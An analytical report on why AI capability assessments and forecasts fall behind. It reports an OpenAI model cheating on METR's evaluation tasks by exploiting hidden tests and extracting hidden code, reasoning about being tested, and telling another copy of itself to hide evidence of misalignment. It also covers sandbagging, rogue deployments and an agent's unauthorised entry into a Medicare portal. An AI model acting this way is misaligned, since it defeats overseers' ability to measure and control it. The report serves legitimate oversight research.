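Even a suite with enough hard tasks gives a usable measurement only if the model does the tasks as intended. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

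| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than a year of progress on the fastest trend. The model would be below the earlier example's 40-hour threshold on METR's standard method and well above it on the other two.

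When a model cheats on a task, assessors don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting every such run as a failure therefore tends to make the model look weaker than it is, while counting them all as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. For cyberoffense, the cheating is relevant evidence, since finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is close to the ability that assessors worry about.

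METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is sensible for one model, but a forecaster can't use it as new evidence for the trend, because METR relied on the trend to reach it. Relying on the trend would also have hidden a sudden jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities.

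### Tests that are tidier than real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. Real work often has unclear instructions and results that a computer can't score, so a good score on METR's tasks can make a system look more dangerous than it is.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. Agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%) or writing code for the systems that run models (25%).

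Fitting METR's success curve to the middle of each time band makes these figures comparable with METR's own. The fit gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, compared with the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a leading model in spring. But the implied doubling time is about five months, which is within METR's range. On this rough calculation, tidy tests overstate a system's abilities much more than its rate of improvement.

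The results differ at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine. He calculates that projections based on general capability scores are 33 and 41 times these figures, and argues that the gap is growing. The fitted curve supports his point about reliability, since its 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

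Part of Naam's gap comes from how METR defines human time, which is how long a task takes a capable person who is new to it. Naam reports that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even with the full tenfold difference, tests would overstate the horizon by a factor of three or four. His comparison also uses projected horizons rather than measured ones.

The overstatement probably matters less for some dangers than for others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents were strongest at tasks where success is easy to check, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. A test made up of easily checked tasks may therefore be a fair guide to whether a model can find a flaw in a program, but a poor guide to whether it can plan an attack or run a research project.

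### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), backed by more than 30 countries and organisations, concludes that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

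A model that recognises a test might try just as hard, or it might deliberately underperform, which researchers often call sandbagging. The size of the error depends on which tests the model recognises and how it responds.

Suppose a model recognises a random 20.6% of its tests and deliberately fails them. Its success rate at every task length drops to 79.4% of the true rate. With the simplest version of METR's curve, where *b* is 1, the task length at which it appears to succeed half the time falls to about 59% of its real time horizon. A true horizon of 16 hours would look like 9.4 hours, an error equal to about 68 days of progress on the fastest trend. An assessor could allow for that with a larger safety margin. But if the model recognised only the biological weapons tests and failed them all, its overall average score would barely change, but the most important result would be worthless.

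One way to look for this is to read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, and METR saw the model think at length about its evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

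METR found such open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, partly because the company avoids training the model to make its reasoning look good. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Later assessors therefore can't treat a falling rate of visible test recognition as good news without knowing how the developer trained the model.

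Commentary on newer models raises the same concern with less evidence. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about both sandbagging and attempts to game the grader. Sandbagging lowers scores and gaming the grader raises them, so evaluators can't tell from a single score which is affecting it.

### Evidence too expensive to keep current

Laboratory trials avoid many of these problems because they measure what people achieve with a model's help, but they are slow. The trial with 153 novices ended in August 2025, and METR's trends imply that time horizons grew between 5-fold and 35-fold from then to November 2026. Those figures are for software tasks, and nobody knows how much of the growth carries over to laboratory work. An assessor judging a late-2026 model has to extrapolate from the old trial or rely on written tests.

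The missing evidence leaves the danger uncertain, and the direction of the error depends on what the assessor uses in its place. Treating the old result as current understates the danger if newer models help novices more, while relying on written tests may overstate it, because they have tended to exaggerate the practical benefit.

A repeat of the trial at the same size would be too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. If 6.6% of the people without AI finish, a study needs about 315 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is about four times as many people in total as the original trial had, and each would need weeks of supervised laboratory time. A developer could release several models during such a study.

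Companies can assess automated research quickly by surveying their staff. According to The Indian Express, METR collected informal polls and interviews in which Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR estimated that the company's overall pace had only about doubled. The two numbers measure different things, since a person can write code much faster without the company's models improving any faster. An assessor with only the survey would probably overestimate the danger.

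### What companies let assessors see

Outside assessors depend on companies for much of their evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust. METR had unusually broad access for this report, and quite different access in two other projects that year.

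| METR's project in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models with their unedited reasoning, and private information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | Could withdraw without public notice and redact its own private information, but had no right to approve the final report |
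| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a "railfree" version, unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Had a legal right to review and approve the publication |
| Anthropic's research pace, August to November | Internal test scores, data on training and efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | Could redact any private information |

METR has acknowledged that these terms affected the Frontier Risk Report. It relies on good relationships with the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Companies could also withdraw silently, which could bias the published sample because a company that expected a bad result could leave. These pressures make danger look smaller, though METR stands by its conclusions and four large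 developers stayed to the end.

The work on Anthropic's research pace gives the best indication of how much access matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A team with less time or data could have stopped at one of the answers that METR later abandoned. Anthropic still withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

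The public saw much less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

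That is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy also means that later assessors can use METR's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence for it. If a later finding contradicts one of METR's premises, only people with the private version can tell whether the conclusion still holds.

Public and private versions of a report can also differ in how confident they sound. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. Someone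 planning the next assessment would act very differently on an estimate of 1.97 than on the public statement.

Evaluators also have little time. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, because it has to set up access, elicit the model's abilities and check suspicious runs by hand. In the summer of 2026, METR still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the strongest models. Capabilities can also advance during a longer investigation. On the fastest trend, the time horizon would grow by about 80% during the 11 weeks that METR spent on Anthropic.

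Testing a finished model also shows little about how the developer made it. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only made it better at avoiding detection. To find out, an assessor needs deep access to the company's internal systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies currently decide who gets this access, but Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access.

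### Models in use between reports

An assessment tied to a public release misses whatever the company does with a model before then. METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than a single check at release for finding risks from misalignment, and the Frontier Risk Report was its first attempt. But periodic reports also leave gaps. METR closed its assessment window on 16 March and published 64 days later, on 19 May. It tentatively planned a repeat for late 2026.

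Leaving out internal models can change the forecast as well as the current assessment. thezvi reports that the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress was about 1.7 without its recent internal models and about 1.9 with them. A forecaster who saw only public models would have underestimated the pace and had weaker evidence that it had changed.

Companies may also get more out of a model than an assessor does. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents was worth $2,400 at public prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, about twice as much as in September. If an evaluator spends far less on each task, its score is a lower bound on what the company's own staff can already achieve. This matters most for automated research, where the risk comes from the staff's own use of the model.

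### When a gap makes no difference to the decision

More evidence is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. They list the declining reliability of pre-release tests among the main developments since their previous report, and a foreword by India's technology minister mentions limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps. However, they report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards instead of waiting to fill the gaps in evidence, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

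The rule from the biology case shows when this works. Suppose safeguards are worth applying when the probability of a crossing is above 1%, and the assessor puts that probability at 20%. The assessor could drop the safeguards after a reassuring result from a new trial only if that result were about 25 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

No realistic trial would come close to justifying the removal of the safeguards. Suppose a dangerous model is one that doubles a novice's odds of success. A trial the size of the one with 153 people would miss this effect 64% of the time, so a reassuring result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 14%. With 315 people in each group, a reassuring result would lower it to 5%. The developer would keep the safeguards in both cases, so the lack of a trial doesn't affect its decision.

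This reply depends on the safeguards working and covering every route to the model, which was untrue of Anthropic's classifiers. Safeguards against customer misuse also do little about risks from a model's use inside the company. And treating a threshold as crossed doesn't help forecast when the next one will be crossed.

The gap matters most where the precaution is expensive. Halting development might cost a tenth of the loss it is meant to prevent, instead of a hundredth. The assessor would then halt at a probability of 20% and continue at 5%, so the result of the larger trial could affect whether development stops, even though it made no difference to the safeguards.

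## How a developer can change its path between assessments

An assessor with all the evidence about today's model would still have to guess how the developer will build the next one. Developers can make models more capable in several ways within the three to six months that often separate assessments. Each way changes a different quantity, so an assessor who tracks only one quantity will miss some of these improvements.

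Most of these changes are ordinary innovation. Rules can encourage some of them, since a limit on training compute gives a developer a reason to look for gains that don't count towards the limit. A developer could also use any of these changes to hide a change of course, but an old forecast can fail in the same way whatever the motive.

| Change | How long it takes | What moves | Which forecast fails |
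|---|---|---|---|
| Less pretraining, more reinforcement learning | Months | Training compute can fall while ability rises | Predictions from training compute |
| Better algorithms | One training run, once researchers have the idea | Efficiency | Predictions that assume the old rate of efficiency gains |
| Distillation from a stronger model | One smaller training run, once the stronger model exists | The small model's own training compute falls | Predictions from a model's size or training compute |
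| More computation at run time | No time, if the model already allows it | Computation per answer | Predictions from training compute, and old results from lower settings |
| New software around the model | As little as changing a setting | No training input | Old test results, and the expected gap after a precursor |
| AI systems doing the research | Builds up over months | The pace of all the other gains | Any trend with a fixed doubling time |

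### Less pretraining, more reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers shape it for use, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training in most models, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

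The balance between pretraining and post-training began to shift around September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers could now gain at least as much from tripling post-training as from tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training.

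OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. That had never happened before in the GPT series. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, whereas a forecaster relying on training compute would have expected it to be the weaker model.

Competition seems to have driven the choice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had no time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

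The same shift shows up across the industry. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, which compounds to 56-fold over the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most of the best models released in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and increasing it further would then be as expensive as increasing the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected that the pace would not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. A forecast based on training compute could fail for a year or two and then start working again. An assessor would need to ask the developer how it divides its compute between pretraining and post-training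 to know whether such a forecast was currently reliable.

Counting only final training runs also leaves out most of a developer's effort. Epoch AI found from media reports that OpenAI used most of its computation in 2024 for experiments. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion that year to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the training run for its flagship model probably shrank.

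### Better algorithms and distillation

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers can use it in the next training run without buying hardware or making the run larger. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about threefold to about sixtyfold. The estimates differ partly because of what they measure, since a method can save far more computation on one benchmark than on another, a caveat Epoch AI gives for its own tenfold estimate.

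The choice of estimate for efficiency growth makes a large difference even over six months. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of √5, or 2.2, in half a year. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of √3, or 1.7, in the same six months, so effective compute grows 3.9 times. If efficiency improves sixteenfold a year, it improves fourfold in six months, and effective compute grows 8.9 times.

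| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute over six months | Days until effective compute has quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.9 times | 187 |
| 7-fold | 5.9 times | 142 |
| 16-fold | 8.9 times | 115 |
| 60-fold | 17.3 times | 89 |

The sevenfold row matches Anthropic's 2025 estimate that effective compute normally grew about 35-fold a year, if its training compute grew at the fivefold rate. The six-month forecast differs by a factor of 4.5 between the top and bottom rows, which is twice the factor by which training compute grows in that time. An assessor who knew the developer's hardware plans exactly would still not know how fast its algorithms were improving, which affects the forecast more.

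Suppose the developer has agreed to new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and both sides assume that efficiency triples each year. They schedule the tests for day 187. If efficiency is actually improving sixteenfold a year, the tests were due on day 115, and effective compute has grown more than ninefold by day 187.

The table also assumes that gains arrive smoothly, but some come in jumps. If, between two assessments, a developer adopts a method that cuts the compute it needs tenfold, on top of ordinary threefold progress, effective compute grows 39 times in that half-year instead of 3.9. Averaged over several years, the same method would look like a modest rise in the yearly rate. Barnett and Thiergart mention that novel algorithmic progress could disrupt forecasts even by assessors with a good record.

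Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that a small model acquires much of a large model's skill with less computation. This makes training compute hard to define. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the computation that went into the larger model that generated its training data. If the large model took 100 units and the small one 5, the total could be 5 or 105. An assessor who sees only the small model could count 5 units and wrongly conclude that training had become much more efficient.

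Distillation requires a stronger model to exist first, so it affects how soon cheaper models catch up more than how far a developer's best model can go. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear in the leading models to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. Distillation is only one possible reason, but a lag that short means an assessor who skips small models because of their size may have to reconsider after one or two half-yearly cycles.

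### One model, two scores on the same day

Developers can also improve a model's performance without retraining it. The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The benchmark doesn't test a dangerous capability, but its organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran the same model with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task).

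In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored at best 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

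| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score without any retraining. But the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, and the best run was also the cheapest. With the adapter, effort hardly affected the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. An assessor who varied only the amount of reasoning would have missed most of the available gain.

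OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

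Those two settings were already standard in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding product, Codex. The test had measured the model in a weaker form than customers used, and OpenAI hadn't changed course. But if OpenAI had invented the settings that month, the result would have been the same. A reassuring score would have stopped being valid without any training run that an assessor could have taken as a warning. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for the missing points, but a developer has much less reason to do so when the test measures help with weapons.

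The July result would have given an assessor some idea of how much to allow for better elicitation, though not enough. The two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Adding the same allowance to Astra's 62.7% gives a ceiling of about 88%, well short of 99.9%. (OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize a partly private set, so the comparison is rough.)

People outside the company can build better software too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is the vendor's own claim, and the two scores may not come from the same set of games. But if it's roughly right, customers could produce the jump after release, when the developer has already finished its assessment.

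Which score an assessor should use depends on the purpose. To follow a trend, they need scores from the same harness each time. TNW notes that a widely repeated comparison, which it had also published, set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. To judge danger, an assessor needs the highest score that anyone in the threat model could get, so the adapter's figure is the relevant one.

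Such gains don't repeat indefinitely. A developer can switch on a memory feature only once, so better software tends to raise the level of ability without necessarily making the trend steeper.

### AI systems doing the research

Automated research can steepen the trend in capabilities, because it speeds up the search for better algorithms, training methods and software. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was speeding up its work.

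Anthropic has since measured how much of its AI R&D work it delegates to Claude, and published the figure in September alongside other measures of its pace, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The scale it uses, developed by Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

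The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for companies to make such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

In the same month, Anthropic's Risk Report found that the company's pace of progress had not doubled. The two findings are compatible. If research tasks took equal time and were done one after another, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while nothing else changed, the research would still take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any doubling would have to come mostly from work in which Claude assists a person. METR's investigators heard much the same from Anthropic's researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

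Faster researchers don't always make progress faster either. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic warns in its own policy that doubling inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, since experiments still need computation and time.

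The August finding now looks out of date. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, six months now bring about as much progress as eleven months did then. Across METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 times, six months bring as much as 8 to 18 months did.

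Anthropic also trains new models in quick succession. According to The Indian Express, it finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. By the time METR finished its investigation, an assessment of the July model was two models behind. This happened well within the three to six months that Anthropic's policy allows between Risk Reports.

Critics had questioned whether AI was responsible for any of this. Tom's Hardware observed that *When AI builds itself* didn't separate AI's contribution from those of computation, data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay a "bait and switch" because he thought it showed faster coding under human direction. METR has answered part of Tom's Hardware's objection, since it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Critics can't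 check METR's estimate of AI's share because of the redactions. Marcus is still right that people direct the work. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold also depends on the baseline. Its policy requires both double the expected rate and double the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. METR warned, Infobae reports, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold speed-up over the baseline would be about 1.6-fold over that stretch. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Cotra nevertheless reads METR's findings as showing that the threshold has been crossed. McCandlish said in November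 that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of where it stands.

For a forecaster, whether AI's contribution is growing matters more than which side of the threshold it is on. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further gains over the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in this. If AI's contribution keeps growing, a doubling time measured over the past year will be too long for the next six months.

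### The case that overall trends survive

These changes of method might matter less than they seem to, because measures of general ability have risen steadily through them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, much as Ho and colleagues did. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. The rate barely changed over those two years, even though developers moved computation into reinforcement learning, lengthened the models' reasoning and began handing research to AI.

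Such steadiness makes sense because several companies compete, and when one company's method stalls, another's model usually takes the lead. Developers also tend to adopt a new method when the returns on the old one are falling, so the new method's gains make up for the slowdown instead of speeding up growth.

But the line is straight partly because of where it starts. Over the same period, models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so a forecast based on them would have been 8 points too low after one year. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year compared with 8. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models.

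Even that acceleration would have caused only a limited error in a forecast covering one assessment cycle. Someone who extrapolated the old pace for six months would have predicted a rise of 4 points and seen about 7.5. The shortfall of 3.5 points equals roughly three months of progress at the new pace, which a somewhat larger safety margin could cover. The shortfall would also have been hard to notice, because the 90% intervals around the scores of early reasoning models are 3 to 5 points wide. The error would become serious if the forecaster kept assuming the old pace for three cycles, because the forecast would then be more than 10 points too low.

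A steady index is much less reassuring about any particular ability. Suppose an index averages ten abilities, each rising 7 points in six months. If one of them instead rises by 27, the index rises by 9, and the extra 2 points are too small to distinguish from measurement error. Something like this happened with Astra. The index stayed close to its trend, while the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose within a few months from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change". Percentage scores climb fastest in the middle of their range, which exaggerates such jumps. Still, an assessor worried about that ability would have had no warning from the general trend.

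Steady progress across the industry can also hide a change at one developer, especially when the change is clearest in unreleased models. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found mixed signs soon after Mythos appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% reliability, but on or slightly below it at 80%. METR now dates the faster pace from October 2025, so it was already under way when the public data still looked ambiguous.

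A forecaster can reasonably use the overall trend to predict general ability over the next six months, with a few months added to the margin. For a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, the trend can't replace new tests after the developer changes its method, because the next gain may be mostly in that ability.

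## What outsiders can observe of the change

Regulators, rivals, independent evaluators and the public see a company's changes of method only indirectly. Although a new data centre is easy to notice, a better training method may leave no public sign until the company releases a model that uses it.

| Sign | What it reveals | Delay | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction and power use | An upper limit on computation | Often none, since building comes before use | Anyone with satellite images or open records |
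| Chip counts | A tighter limit on computation | Depends on reporting | Owners, suppliers and any government that collects the figures |
| Declared training runs | How a developer used its chips | Depends on the reporting schedule | Whoever receives the declarations |
| Published models | What a finished model can do | Often months after training | Everyone |
| Company reports | The company's own view of its models and risks | Weeks to months | Everyone, after redaction |
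| Staff disclosures | New methods and priorities | Potentially days | Whoever the employee tells |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal models, code and data | Short for the evaluators, months for their readers | The evaluators, then the public in part |

### Buildings, power and chips

Training a leading model takes a large data centre, and outsiders can often see one being built before a developer can use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists satellite and aerial images, information from suppliers, financial audits and inspections among the ways to find such sites, but treats these as supplements to stronger methods.

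Outsiders can roughly estimate the number of chips at a site from its power use. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site drawing 150 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. Over 90 days, those chips would supply nine million chip-days of computation.

That figure limits what the developer could train there, but it doesn't show what the chips are doing. If the developer moved 20,000 of them from serving customers to reinforcement learning, it would gain 1.8 million chip-days of training in the same period without a new building, and perhaps without much change in power use. An algorithmic idea is even harder to observe from outside. Baker and colleagues prefer to track computation because algorithms and data take up far less physical space than chips, and electricity has many other uses.

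METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up, so an outsider with a perfect record of Anthropic's chips could not have explained it from that record.

### Two tasks for a verifier

A government or international body could learn more by requiring developers to declare how they use their chips and then checking the declarations. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, worked out how this might be done for large-scale uses, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They divide the checking into two tasks.

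One task for the verifier is to confirm that the developer trained or ran the declared model as it claims, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. The verifier can confirm these properties by, for example, checking the results of a biological weapons test.

The other task is to check that no large undeclared uses exist. The verifier accounts for the computation at every known data centre, and looks for data centres or large scattered collections of chips that nobody has declared. If both tasks succeed, then every large-scale use complies with the rules. Small violations among declared and undeclared uses could still add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

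Checking declared uses could reveal a reallocation within a known cluster, because the declarations would include model weights, training code and data. But forecasters might not hear about it, because the checks would run on secure equipment that protects trade secrets by releasing very little information, perhaps only whether the developer complied. If a new algorithm tripled the developer's efficiency, the result could still be just "compliant" unless the rules required the developer to report efficiency gains. Rules about testing would help forecasters more directly. One example rule in the paper would require tests at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance, and a verifier could confirm that the developer ran them when due.

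Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Governments could start on these last three with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The hardware could eventually be more precise, but as of July 2025 much of it didn't exist or hadn't been tested under pressure. Baker and colleagues expect parties to be able to circumvent it until research has advanced substantially.

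Their comparison of the six methods gives no detection probabilities. They mention 90% only as an example of how sure a verifier might want to be. The two tasks contain four claims to confirm, so a verifier who is 90% sure of each, with independent errors, can be only about 66% sure of all four. To be 90% sure of all four, the verifier would need to be about 97.4% sure of each.

The accounts would also have to be precise. A run on 5,000 chips for 90 days uses 5% of the computation the 100,000-chip site supplies in that time, so accounts with a margin of error larger than 5% couldn't show whether it had happened. Some of the fastest changes, such as new software around a finished model, need far less computation than such a run. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale uses mostly outside their scope, partly to limit government intrusion, but concede that even small-scale use of a leading model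 might be dangerous.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anyone can test a released model, but the result shows what the developer could do some time ago. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026 and still had not released it when METR published its findings on 5 November, at least 97 days later.

OpenAI revealed a similar gap in October 2026, when it published mathematics produced by a model it had not released. Mathematicians could check the work without access to the model, and anyone who had tested only OpenAI's public models could have underestimated what the company already had. The release set a lower bound on the model's mathematical ability, but OpenAI chose the field, and outsiders got little evidence about the model's abilities in biology or cyberattack.

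Company reports give outsiders some information about the change. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, about six weeks before METR published its figure of 1.9. METR's figure is higher partly because it counts unreleased models, so the pace may not have risen that much in six weeks. But people who relied on the public documents were still learning about Anthropic's progress well after it happened.

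### How late the news arrives

Several events from 2026 have dates that allow the delay to be measured.

| What happened | When | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | 84 days |
| Claude models broke into real organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it | Three to four months for the earliest |
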